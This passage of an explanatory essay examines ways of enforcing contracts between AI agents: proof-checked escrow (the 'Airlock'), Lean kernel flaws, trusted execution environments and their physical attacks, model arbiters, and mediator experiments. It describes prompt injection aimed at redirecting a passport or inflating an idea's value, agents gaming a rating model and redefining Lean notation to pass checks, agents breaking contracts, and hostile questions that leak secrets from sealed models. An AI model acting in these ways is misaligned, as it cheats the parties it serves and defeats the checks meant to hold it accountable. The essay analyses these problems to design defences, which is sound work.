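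The idea comes from *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), which considers a computer that receives a program from an untrusted source. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only certain parts of memory. Both sides compute from the program a formula that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the policy. The sender supplies a proof of the formula and the receiver checks it. Because the receiver computes the formula too, the sender can't substitute an easier one. If someone tampers with the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. Necula wrote that a simple version of the checker takes only "a couple of pages of code".

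*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) had already tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application needs. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, once per program. The main difficulty was producing the proofs, which language models have since made much easier. In that system, the sender of a program proved the whole program safe before it ran. In the new framework, an agent proves one action at a time, because it chooses each action after seeing the result of the last.

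### The travel contract

In the main example of *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent, which works for the agency's benefit. The Airlock holds the passport file and, in escrow, the agency's €300 fee.

| Part of the contract | Terms |
|---|---|
| Budget clause | Commitments, including fees, never exceed €2,000 |
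| Passport clause | The passport goes only to the designated consulate |
| Hotel clause | Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Expert | A model with a fixed prompt rates hotels from photos and reviews |
| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Settlement | On proof of the goal, the Airlock pays the agency €300 |
| Termination | If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the €300 |

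The agent can act only through the tools that the contract lists, such as one for booking a hotel and one for sending the passport. Each tool comes with a model, which describes everything that can happen while the tool runs. From the clauses and the model, the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove. Let a state s be a possible set of records (bookings, spending, ratings and so on), and let C(s) mean that the clauses hold in it. Leaving delays aside, the agent must prove that

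for every state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see, and every state s′ that the action can reach from s, C(s′) holds.

So if the agent could see only that earlier spending was between €1,000 and €1,200, it would have to allow for €1,200. The model must also include at least one possible s′. Otherwise, an action that the model did not cover would pass automatically, because a claim about all of an action's outcomes is true when it has none.

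The agency's agent first tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for €260. The expert hasn't rated the hotel, so the booking would break the hotel clause. The statement to prove is therefore false, and the Airlock rejects the request. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock returns the recorded answer.

The expert rates another hotel, the Aurora, at 8, and the agent asks to book the first night there for up to €900. The booking can fail and leave the records unchanged, or succeed and add at most €900 to the spending. The proof covers both cases and shows that spending stays below €2,000, nobody has received the passport, and no booked hotel has a rating below 7. The Airlock accepts the proof and books the room.

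Later the agent downloads its email and finds a message, supposedly from the visa office, asking for the passport to be sent to a different address. The agent tries to send it there, but the contract approves only the consulate, so no proof exists that the request complies and the Airlock rejects it. The Airlock does this without recognising the message as a prompt injection. The clause protects the family whether the message fooled the agent or the agent was working for a thief.

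An ordinary permission system would need a rule, set in advance, for which bookings to allow. A limit of €600 a night would keep three nights within the budget, but it would also reject a plan with nights at €900, €500 and €500, which total €1,900. The Airlock accepts any plan whose steps the agent can justify one by one.

### Keeping the clauses at every moment

By the framework's central theorem, the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests. The proof is by induction. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses. It accepts an action only with a proof that the clauses will still hold afterward, and whatever the Airlock does between actions also preserves them.

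Another theorem covers payment. The settlement procedure can start only when the goal holds, and it needs no approval from the family. In the example, the agent claims the €300 while the visa is pending, and the Airlock rejects the request. The same request succeeds once the consulate has granted the visa. The family therefore can't withhold the final payment the way GPT-5.6-Sol often did in the catering game. If the contract is still open as the deadline approaches, the Airlock starts the refund automatically.

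Some things change while the agent does nothing, so the Airlock must keep a reserve. Suppose an agent rents computers at €3 a minute, and stopping them takes up to 10 minutes. Let b be the bill so far, r the rate, h the time needed to stop and B the budget. The clause is then

b + r × h ≤ B.

If the budget is €2,000, the Airlock must begin stopping the computers before the bill passes €1,970, and the agent can never spend the last €30 on anything except stopping them.

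In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) take a simpler approach, in which a program monitors what an agent consumes and ends the contract when it reaches a limit. They cite a case in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. In one of their experiments, on tasks that agents repeat and refine, limits cut the use of tokens (the units of text that models process) by 90%. But the program measures a step's token use only after the step is finished, so the last step can exceed the limit. That is usually tolerable for computing costs, but not for the passport, which nobody can recall once it has reached the wrong address.

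### What the guarantees depend on

None of the framework's seven assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. They do require a good deal of everything around it.

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a "proof" that €2,100 is less than €2,000 |
| The models cover everything the tools can do to the records | A retry adds a second booking, which the model leaves out |
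| The Airlock's own actions preserve the clauses | It starts closing the contract too late to meet the deadline |
| The machine runs the agreed program | Someone changes the hotel's name after the proof check |
| The records remain true of the world | A hotel charges a fee that never appears in the records |
| The clauses express what the parties need | The agreed budget leaves out a cost that the family cares about |
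| The agent can affect the world only through the Airlock | The agent has its own password to the payment account |

Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, lets the parties confirm which program is running, so they don't need to trust the machine's owner not to tamper with it. The Airlock runs the agent in a sealed environment, without the passwords or network access it would need to act directly. But if the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company still receives whatever the agent sends to the model.

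The records are harder to secure, because their accuracy depends on other businesses. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* shows this for payments. For each payment instruction j, let a be the amount that merchants actually charge, u the limit that the payment provider has set, and r the amount that the Airlock has reserved. The budget is safe if

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ for every j, and the reserved amounts add up to at most B.

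The Airlock can ensure that uⱼ ≤ rⱼ by reserving the money before it sends the instruction. But aⱼ ≤ uⱼ holds only if the provider refuses charges above the limit, and no proof about the Airlock can establish that. Similarly, an authentic hotel confirmation shows that the booking service confirmed a room, but the hotel may cancel it the next day. If the goal requires only a confirmation, the agency can collect its fee even if the hotel cancels. The paper recommends that the parties list these dependencies before signing and agree on who is responsible for each one.

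The machine's owner could still favour one side. An owner who sided with the family could cut the agent's connection to its language model until day 30, and the Airlock would refund the €300 without breaking a clause. The theorems guarantee that nothing forbidden happens and that the contract closes by the deadline, but they do not guarantee that anything else permitted happens in time.

### Flaws in the checker

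The framework uses Lean, a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs. A small core program, the kernel, does the final check of each proof. In July 2026 Lean's developers corrected two flaws in the kernel within a week. Either flaw could make the kernel accept any statement. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That flaw did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from possibly dishonest sources. Ramana Kumar found the other, which was worse because, as the developers acknowledged, an attacker could exploit it even when the recipient used comparator.

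One defence is to check each proof with several independently written kernels. According to a June 2026 presentation by Lean, which lists kernels in three programming languages, disagreements between them expose bugs. If all of them must accept a proof, a false proof passes only if it exploits a flaw in every kernel. Kumar's false proof showed that this can happen. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* (2026), it also passed a week-old version of the main independent checker, through an unrelated bug.

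Errors outside the kernel matter too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as checked because of a fault in a function that cuts up text. *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026) describes a memory bug in the software that ran a verified file-compression program. An agent might also change what it has to prove. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* cites agents that redefined the notation in a Lean submission system, which turned a hard statement into a trivial one. The Airlock prevents this by constructing the statement itself, in the kernel's language.

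A kernel is still much better to rely on than a newly written escrow program, because it is small, many people examine it, and every user benefits from each correction. But an agent that submits proofs is well placed to exploit any remaining flaw, and one flaw could expose every contract that uses the same kernel.

### The expert and its recorded verdicts

No formula determines whether a hotel suits a family, so before signing, both parties choose a model and a prompt to serve as the expert and agree to treat its ratings as true. The expert only writes a number into the records, which the Airlock uses like any other number. If a hotel's description completely misleads the expert, the family gets a bad hotel, but the trip still costs at most €2,000 and the passport still goes only to the consulate.

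Recording the verdict stops the agent from asking the expert repeatedly until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose the expert would give a poor hotel a rating of 7 or more on 15% of attempts. An agent that could ask ten times would get at least one such rating with probability 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. With a recorded verdict, the chance stays at 15%.

The agent may still be able to change the question it puts to the expert. In the travel contract, the recorded rating applies only to the same hotel and the same evidence, so adding one photo might allow another attempt. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests that the parties specify which evidence the expert receives, limit repeated attempts and state when new evidence justifies a new rating.

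But an agency that has practised may need only one attempt. It knows the model and the prompt because it agreed to them. Outside the Airlock, it can run the same model on a thousand versions of the Belvedere's description, find one that scores 8 and have the hotel publish it. The official rating will then probably be 8 too. To make this harder, the Airlock could take its reviews from a site that neither party controls and choose them at random after the agent asks for a rating. That helps only if the reviews are genuine, which the record can't establish because it shows only what the expert saw and answered.

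The expert's honest mistakes also cause trouble, because the agent can search for them. Suppose the expert wrongly passes one poor hotel in twenty, and sixty poor hotels pay commissions. On average three of them will pass, and the chance that at least one does is about 95%. The agency can then book whichever of those pays it most. Wrongly rejecting a good hotel matters less here, since the agent can try another.

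In the dataset sale, B has only one file to offer. The Airlock could hold the file and A's $10,000, run the script, have an expert read a random sample of records, and release the file to A and the money to B if the data passes both tests. This would stop A from keeping the data without paying. But the probability of payment for good data, p, and for junk, q, would depend mainly on the expert. If the expert approves good data 90% of the time and junk 5% of the time, the gap is 0.85, which exceeds the 0.6 needed to give B an incentive to do the work honestly. If B can practise with junk until it passes, q approaches 1 and that incentive disappears. If the expert wrongly rejects good data, B has spent $6,000 for nothing, unless the contract allows an appeal.

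### When the consulate changes its procedure

Suppose that a week after the contract is signed, the consulate stops accepting passports directly and sends applicants to a visa centre. The family would agree to the change, but the clause names only the consulate, so the Airlock rejects every attempt to use the centre. After 30 days it refunds the €300, although the agency has done most of the work. A judging arbiter could read the consulate's notice and allow the change. But a genuine notice would look much like the fraudulent email that asked for the passport to be sent to a new address, so an arbiter that accepts one might also accept the other.

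The parties could sign a new contract, but both would have to agree, and the family could now insist on paying €200 instead of €300, a small example of the hold-up problem. The family may also have lost money, because the escrow is separate from the travel budget and the refund doesn't cover the hotels. If the agent booked rooms that can't be cancelled, the family owes up to €2,000 for a trip it can't take. The clauses don't require the agent to book cancellable rooms or to obtain the visa first.

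The agency thus loses its fee if an unforeseen obstacle arises, but a gap in the clauses lets it fulfill the contract in ways that hurt the family. The paper's symbolic statement of the goal requires only that some hotel be booked for each of the three nights, so three hotels in three different countries would satisfy it. The paper's own example of a gap is a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match.

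As a remedy, it proposes a "formalizer" agent that would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that comply with them but nobody would want. This search should catch the three countries and the mismatched dates, but it would catch the new visa procedure only if someone had thought to include procedural changes among the possible events.

The parties could also appoint an expert to decide whether an unexpected change serves the purpose of the trip. The contract would then be nearly as flexible as one with a judge, but anyone who could fool the expert might get the passport. It makes more sense to use experts where a mistake does little harm, as with hotels, and to keep fixed rules for actions nobody can undo.

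An arbiter without judgement would also enforce harmful agreements. The Airlock would enforce price-fixing between two sellers as reliably as a holiday booking. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests requiring extra approval or disclosure for certain contracts, which would bring back a person or institution with discretion.

### What exists so far

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi have published the framework's definitions and computer-checked proofs in Lean, together with code for the Airlock. The theorems hold under the framework's assumptions. The travel session is an illustration that uses simplified proofs. So far, the framework covers one acting agent under one contract. The researchers leave subcontracts and several agents sharing resources to a second paper.

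It is also unclear how well the system would work in practice. Most proofs in the travel contract are simple arithmetic, which Lean can do automatically, but a more complicated contract could require proofs that take a long time to find. Each proof is valid only for a limited number of the Airlock's steps after the agent last saw the records, so a correct proof can arrive too late. The paper proposes measuring how long proofs take, how many requests expire and the total cost of finished work. It says a trial must count completed tasks as well as violations, because an Airlock that rejected every request would never break a clause.

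Payment on proof already exists in mathematics. *SafeVerify*, a tool that checks whether a submitted Lean proof matches an agreed specification, serves TheoremMarketplace, whose smart contracts pay bounties for theorems. Mathematics suits this kind of arbiter unusually well because the buyer wants a proof of a precise statement. The checker can examine the whole product, and no third party can cancel it afterwards.

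## Sealed hardware: AI agents negotiating inside a trusted execution environment

A buyer who can specify a theorem exactly can pay for a proof of it without reading the proof first. Most buyers of information want to see it before they pay, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor, can avoid this problem. The buyer and seller both put their agents inside, the buyer's agent reads all the information, and the TEE erases everything if no sale follows.

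### What the hardware guarantees

Normally, whoever runs a computer can read anything in its memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. The processor keeps all other software out of the sealed area, or enclave, and encrypts what the enclave writes to memory.

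The Airlock relies on remote attestation to show the parties which program is running. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe the exchange:

1. The person checking sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the program and signs it together with the nonce, using a secret key that should never leave the chip.
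3. The person checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.

An altered program fails the comparison, and an old attestation fails because it contains an old nonce.

Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether it judged well. If A and B agree on a script that counts rows, the enclave runs that script, which misses any problem a row count can't detect. If they agree on a language model, both can confirm the model and the prompt, but a line hidden in the customer comments can still fool the model. The purpose of a TEE is to stop the machine's owner from secretly swapping in an arbiter that favours a friend, whether the agreed arbiter is a fixed rule, as with the Airlock, or a model.

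### Selling an idea without giving it away

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that inventors must reveal an idea to sell it, but buyers who have seen the idea can take it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) introduces this problem with the story of John Harrison, an eighteenth-century English clockmaker who built a marine chronometer that solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. He showed it to officials to claim a large public reward, and they spent decades changing the conditions. The paper's title combines "AI" with "NDA", short for non-disclosure agreement.

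In their model, an idea is worth ω if an investor backs it. The inventor alone could realise only a fraction of that, α₀ω. If the inventor reveals a part worth ω̂ and the investor pays a price P, the payoffs are

inventor: P + α₀(ω − ω̂), investor: ω̂ − P.

If the investor takes the idea without paying, P disappears from both lines. The investor always gains by doing this, so the inventor reveals nothing and keeps α₀ω.

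With a TEE, the inventor gives one agent the idea and the investor gives another agent a budget. The agents talk inside the TEE, where the investor's agent can examine the whole idea. If both accept a price, the program sends the idea to the investor and the money to the inventor. If either declines, the program deletes the session.

Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from trade equally, which gives a price of

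P = θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2.

They prove that, with faithful agents and sufficiently secure hardware, the only equilibrium is full disclosure and a sale at this price. Suppose an idea is worth $500,000 with the investor's backing and the inventor could make $100,000 alone, so α₀ is 0.2. The deal adds $400,000, which the two sides split equally, so the price is $300,000 and the investor keeps $200,000. Without the enclave, the inventor makes $100,000 and the investor makes nothing.

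The arbiter in this design is simple, since it only checks whether both agents accepted. The intelligence is in the parties' own agents, so nobody needs a neutral judge of what the idea is worth. The dataset sale could work the same way. A's agent could read B's records, notice that the postcodes don't match the cities, and refuse the deal, leaving A with no copy. But if A accepts and discovers a month later that the labels are wrong, the program will already have paid B and will have no further role.

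### How much the hardware can protect

The companies that run the enclaves might themselves steal a valuable enough idea. Stephenson and colleagues therefore propose splitting the secret among several TEE providers, so that at least k of them must conspire to recover it. If the chance of detection is pₖ and each conspirator would then lose C, theft doesn't pay as long as

(1 − pₖ) × ω/k ≤ pₖ × C, or ω ≤ k × pₖ × C / (1 − pₖ).

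A rough estimate assumes five providers, any three of which can recover the secret. A single breach has a 0.5% chance of detection, and a conspiracy of three has a 4.4% chance because larger plots are easier to notice. The estimate sets C at $7.5 billion, one provider's share of the estimated value of the whole TEE business. The limit is then about $1 billion.

They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is sensitive to them. If three conspirators were no easier to detect than three thieves acting separately, the chance of detection would be 1.5% and the limit about $340 million. If an idea is worth more than the limit, the inventor reveals only as much as the hardware can protect, which works only if part of the idea is valuable by itself.

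### When the agents misjudge the price

The model also allows for random errors in the price the investor's agent offers. A budget cap limits overpayment, and the inventor's agent rejects any offer below the fair price.

Suppose ideas are equally likely to have any value up to $1 million and θ is 0.6, so a cap of $600,000 covers the fair price of even the best idea. For the $500,000 idea, the fair price is $300,000. If an error would make the investor's agent pay $400,000 too much, the cap limits the payment to $600,000, and the investor loses $100,000 instead of $200,000. If the investor's agent offers $50,000 too little, the inventor's agent rejects the $250,000 offer, even though the inventor gets only $100,000 without a sale.

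On average across all ideas, an investor stops making money once the errors range up to $400,000 in either direction without the cap, or up to $600,000 with it.

Stephenson and colleagues describe the arrangement as surprisingly robust, but this depends on the size of the errors. Their appendix considers errors of up to twice θ and finds that the investor's average payoff, as a share of the best idea's value, is

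(6 − 11θ)/24.

This is positive only if θ is below 6/11, which means the inventor alone could realise less than an eleventh of the idea's value. In the example, the investor would lose $25,000 on average.

Assuming that errors are random is also generous. An inventor could put persuasive text or a prompt injection in the idea's description, so that the investor's agent overvalues the idea every time. If every sale then took place at the $600,000 cap, the investor would be overpaying for ideas worth $500,000 on average. The cap would still limit the loss on each deal, whatever trick the inventor used, but the investor would do better not to take part.

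### Whether agents recognise a secure enclave

The inventor's agent also has to disclose the idea, and a language model can't directly detect what kind of machine it is running on because it has only its input to go on. Bottazzi and Park became interested in this after an experiment with the board game Diplomacy, described in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026). They expected enclaves to help language-model players form alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

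They then had ten models from six developers play an inventor's agent answering a buyer's enquiry. Each model tried to sell ten inventions under four conditions, five times each, for 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 |
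| It is in a TEE, according to the prompt | 0.445 |
| The prompt mentions a TEE and an attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| The prompt mentions a TEE and an attestation check fails | 0.091 |

After a failed check, all ten models revealed between 40% and 99% less than when they had only the prompt's claim. A passed check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed more, rising from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each revealed about 71% less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably detect signs of danger but cannot reliably verify safety.

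None of the runs used a real TEE, and the check was a simulated tool that returned "true" or "false". A model that distrusts such a result isn't necessarily wrong, because a dishonest host could fake the tool's answer as easily as the prompt. The rise from 0.303 to 0.445 is more worrying, since it came from a bare claim that anyone could make.

It would be safer to have an ordinary program on the inventor's own computer, rather than the model, check the signature and send the idea to the enclave only if the check passed. The inventor could then instruct the agent to disclose everything, though some models might still withhold some details.

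### A model as the trusted third party

The parties could share a single model that sees both sides' secrets and gives one answer, instead of each bringing an agent. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) argues that a capable model could serve as a trusted third party in this way. The parties agree in advance on the model, the prompt, the inputs it accepts and the outputs it may give.

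In one example, a landlord wants to know whether a business tenant has damaged the property. The model reviews each day's camera recordings and can output only "yes" or "no", so the landlord learns about severe damage without watching the tenant.

They set three conditions:

- The model must keep nothing from one use to the next.
- Fixed rules, which the parties can verify, must control what information goes in and out.
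- The model must be capable of the task and behave as the parties expect.

They acknowledge that current systems meet these conditions only partly. The conditions can also conflict. One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but the answers to twenty well-chosen questions can identify one number among a million. A model that remembers nothing can't detect such a series, so some other program has to limit the number of questions.

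Full attestation requires the parties to have access to the model's weights and the code that runs it, but a dishonest party can then practise on its own copy, as the travel agency could with the hotel expert. Attesting only a hash of secret weights makes such practice harder, but the parties must then trust whoever trained the model.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a model on a task with a definite answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash had to check whether the points of a network were coloured correctly, with three colours and no two connected points the same colour. Across a thousand random networks, it was right 35% of the time. It approved only 14% of the correct colourings, and the published figures imply that it approved roughly 8% of the wrong ones. The difference between these rates, p − q in the dataset sale, was about 0.06, but honest work there requires more than 0.6.

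This was a small model from 2024, far weaker than current ones, but it more often wrote a correct program for the check. A judging arbiter may therefore do better to delegate precise questions to code.

### What a sealed model leaks

Sealing a model does not stop it from revealing secrets in its answers. Duddu and He show this with their "trusted model environment", which puts the proposal into practice. They ran three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in a TEE. In one task, a party supplied a private document, and others who were not entitled to see certain names and details in it asked questions about it.

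The researchers also trained the models to resist questions designed to extract secrets, and had another model inspect every answer and rewrite any that leaked one.

| Questions about a private document | Sealed model alone | With both protections |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that leak under hostile questions | 59–100% | 1–3% |
| Answers that leak under indirect questions | 49–66% | 2–5% |
| Overlap with the correct answer (1 is perfect) | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 |
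| Time per answer | 1.9–3.2 seconds | About 11 seconds, or 40 with a rewrite |

The leakage figures may be somewhat too low. The same model, Qwen3-8B, inspected the answers and later scored them for leaks, so it could miss the same paraphrase twice. But a simple search for the secret words gave similar results.

Attestation added about 0.1% to the running time. It covers the weights, the prompt, the inputs and the answer, so A could later prove that the agreed model gave a particular verdict on a particular file. This would be useful in an appeal, although it wouldn't show that the verdict was correct.

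Reading everything takes much longer. In another task, the model had to read an entire database for each batch of questions so that the machine's owner couldn't tell which records mattered. Duddu and He consider this prohibitive above 100,000 records. At 1.9 seconds per record, reading B's million records would take 22 days, so in practice the model would have to judge a sample.

### Replacing the mediator with cryptography

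Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without a mediator. Suppose three suppliers have 40, 70 and 90 units in stock and want to know only the total. They agree to keep just the last three digits of every sum.

The first supplier splits its stock figure, 40, into 512, 813 and 715, which add up to 2,040 and therefore count as 40. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other two suppliers, who split their own stock figures in the same way. Each supplier then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum, and the three sums add up to 200. No supplier has seen another's stock figure, though two who shared theirs could subtract them from the total to find the third's.

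For more complicated questions, the parties write the calculation as a circuit of simple logical steps. Shumailov and colleagues describe one method in which one party encrypts the circuit and the other evaluates it without seeing the values inside. A and B can use a small circuit to learn whether A's highest price exceeds B's lowest. A circuit could also run a second-price auction without an auctioneer, who could see the bids and add a false one.

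This removes both the operator who might take a bribe and the chip that might leak. But it can replace a mediator only where the parties can write down the function and have enough computing power to run it. Nobody has a formula for "cleaned to a professional standard". A language model is itself a function that one could write as a circuit, but Duddu and He cite a system that needs about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a ruling of 300 tokens would take about 25 hours. The calculation also doesn't verify that the suppliers reported their stock truthfully.

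Cryptography can also let a seller prove selected facts about a product while hiding the rest, but Stephenson and colleagues warn that a buyer may not know which facts to ask for. In their example, a buyer gets proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, expects a forklift and receives an elephant. An agent that can inspect the product itself would know what else to ask.

### Breaking the seal

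In September and October 2025, researchers published three cheap physical attacks on the most widely used TEEs. Those TEEs include Intel's SGX, which seals a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which seal a whole virtual machine. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap. They extended it to newer memory in TEE.fail.

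More attacks followed in 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents another physical device. Three other attacks need only control of the host's software. They are TDXRay (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) and the attacks that the research pages *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* describe.

| Attack | Hardware | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
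| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Physical access and a device costing under €50 | Protected data |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Physical access, under $1,000 and 45 minutes | Forged attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access, under $1,000 and about 15 minutes | Secret keys and, on Intel, forged attestations |
| DDRop | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access, control of the server and a low-cost device | Interference with sealed machines and, on TDX, forged attestations |
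| TDXRay | Intel TDX | Control of the host's software | Prompts that users send to a language model |
| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Power to read and change memory, and forged attestations |
| Skyfall | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Data from sealed machines |

Forged attestations do the most damage to an arbiter. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) passed Nvidia's attestation check for AI hardware while running the work with no protection. In a sale, A could receive valid evidence that the agreed judge was running, when in fact someone else was reading A's secrets and writing the verdict.

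The manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are "out of scope". AMD took the same position and said it planned no countermeasures, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. AMD did register Skyfall as a vulnerability. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but TEE.fail, DDRop and TDXRay all work against TDX.

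### Who holds the machine

These attacks make it essential to know who has access to the computer, which ordinary attestation doesn't reveal. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes an Intel TDX attestation from Google's cloud that carried no Google signature, so it looked the same as one from a machine in a basement. Amazon and Microsoft do sign statements that a machine is in their clouds.

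Even a genuine attestation may come from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported research in which an attacker could redirect a customer's data from the verified server to a compromised one.

If B provides the machine, B can pose as the neutral arbiter. If a stranger provides it, B can bribe the stranger, who has access to the hardware, even though bribing the program inside would be pointless. KU Leuven's researchers say their attack can leave no trace, so A might never learn why it lost.

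Splitting a secret among providers protects it in storage, but an agent has to read the whole idea to judge it. One machine then holds everything, unless the agent itself runs under multi-party computation, which takes minutes per token. For a single machine and a 0.5% chance of detection, the formula for theft gives a limit of about 0.5% of what the operator would lose. That is about $38 million for a cloud company with $7.5 billion at stake, but only $500 for a small operator with $100,000 at stake, far less than the price of the dataset. If theft leaves no trace, the limit is zero for both.

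A large cloud company that neither party controls is therefore the sensible host for A and B. It has little reason to risk its business over $10,000, and its guards and access controls make the machines hard for outsiders to reach. But KU Leuven names maintenance staff as possible attackers, and a technician has much less to lose than the company. Governments can also compel a company to hand over data. According to the essay, the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and forbid the company to tell the customer. This risk hardly matters for customer records worth $10,000, but it might for an invention with military uses.

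Using several operators makes false verdicts easier to catch but leaks more likely. Suppose five operators run the same judge and compare verdicts, and each has an independent 2% chance of being corrupt. A false verdict goes unnoticed only if all five are corrupt, a chance of about three in a billion. But each operator holds the secret, so there is a 9.6% chance that at least one is corrupt and can leak it. Comparing verdicts also works only if honest copies of the judge always agree. This is easy to ensure with a fixed rule, while a language model needs carefully controlled settings to give the same answer on every machine.

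## Laboratory tests: fixed rules, code and a language-model judge

A language model that gives the same verdict on every machine may still judge better or worse than a fixed rule, and few experiments have compared the two. Sajja and Zimmermann found that their agents broke contracts when it suited them, but they list arbitration among the subjects their benchmark doesn't cover.

Other experiments from 2026 partly fill the gap. In CoopEval, a third party carries out published rules without error. In a set of simulated markets, a program looks for signs of wrongdoing and fines the agents it catches. CT-Bench comes closest to a direct comparison because its agents make the same kind of agreement, which either a program or a language model then applies.

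### Handing the move to a mediator

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested several ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. One of their games is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs in points, the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the dataset sale, a player always does better by defecting, here by 1 point, so two selfish players get 1 point each when they could have had 2 each.

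A delegation mediator is a third party to whom players can hand their move, and whose plan they can read in advance. Take a mediator with this plan: if both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one delegates, it defects for that one. Each player now has three choices, which earn the following points:

| Your choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
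| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A player never gets less by delegating than by defecting, and gets more if the other player also delegates, in which case both get 2. A player can therefore delegate without trusting anyone except the mediator.

The mediator's plan for a lone delegator is essential. If the mediator cooperated for that player too, the player would get 0 against a defector, and the defector would earn 3. A sample prompt in the paper's appendix contains a mediator with this fault.

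An escrow that swaps A's money for B's file, and returns either deposit if the other never arrives, works like the safe version. But a mediator can make only the moves that a party can delegate to it. B can delegate the delivery of the file but not the work of cleaning it, so B can still deposit a junk file.

Safety may also reduce trade. In the marketplace simulation in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents propose mediators and vote on them. Their instructions warn that a mediator that cancels a trade when only one party delegates "prevents exploitation but may discourage use".

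### Making a defector pay

A payment contract leaves the moves to the players and changes what the moves earn. In CoopEval, a contract attaches a payment to each move and takes effect only if every player signs. If a defector has to pay the other player 2 points, the prisoner's dilemma becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| You defect | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

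A lone defector gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the player it tried to exploit gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperating the better choice, because defecting gains 1 point in the original game.

In the dataset sale, A gains $10,000 by not paying and B gains $6,000 by not delivering. If whoever broke the agreement owed the other side $11,000, both would do better to keep it.

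For this to work, someone has to find out who broke it. Let d be the chance that the arbiter penalises a player who defected, f the chance that it penalises one who cooperated, and t the payment. Cooperating is the better move only if

(d − f) × t > 1.

With a payment of 2 points, the gap between d and f must exceed 0.5, much as the escrow needed a gap of 0.6 between p and q. Like B's deposit, a larger payment makes up for a worse arbiter, but an honest player then loses more from a wrong ruling.

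CoopEval assumes perfect enforcement, so d is 1 and f is 0. The software that runs the game knows every move and transfers the points itself. Nobody can dispute a ruling, hide a breach, run out of money or bribe the mediator. The experiment therefore measures how well agents use a perfect arbiter, not how close a real one can come to perfection.

### What rational players could achieve

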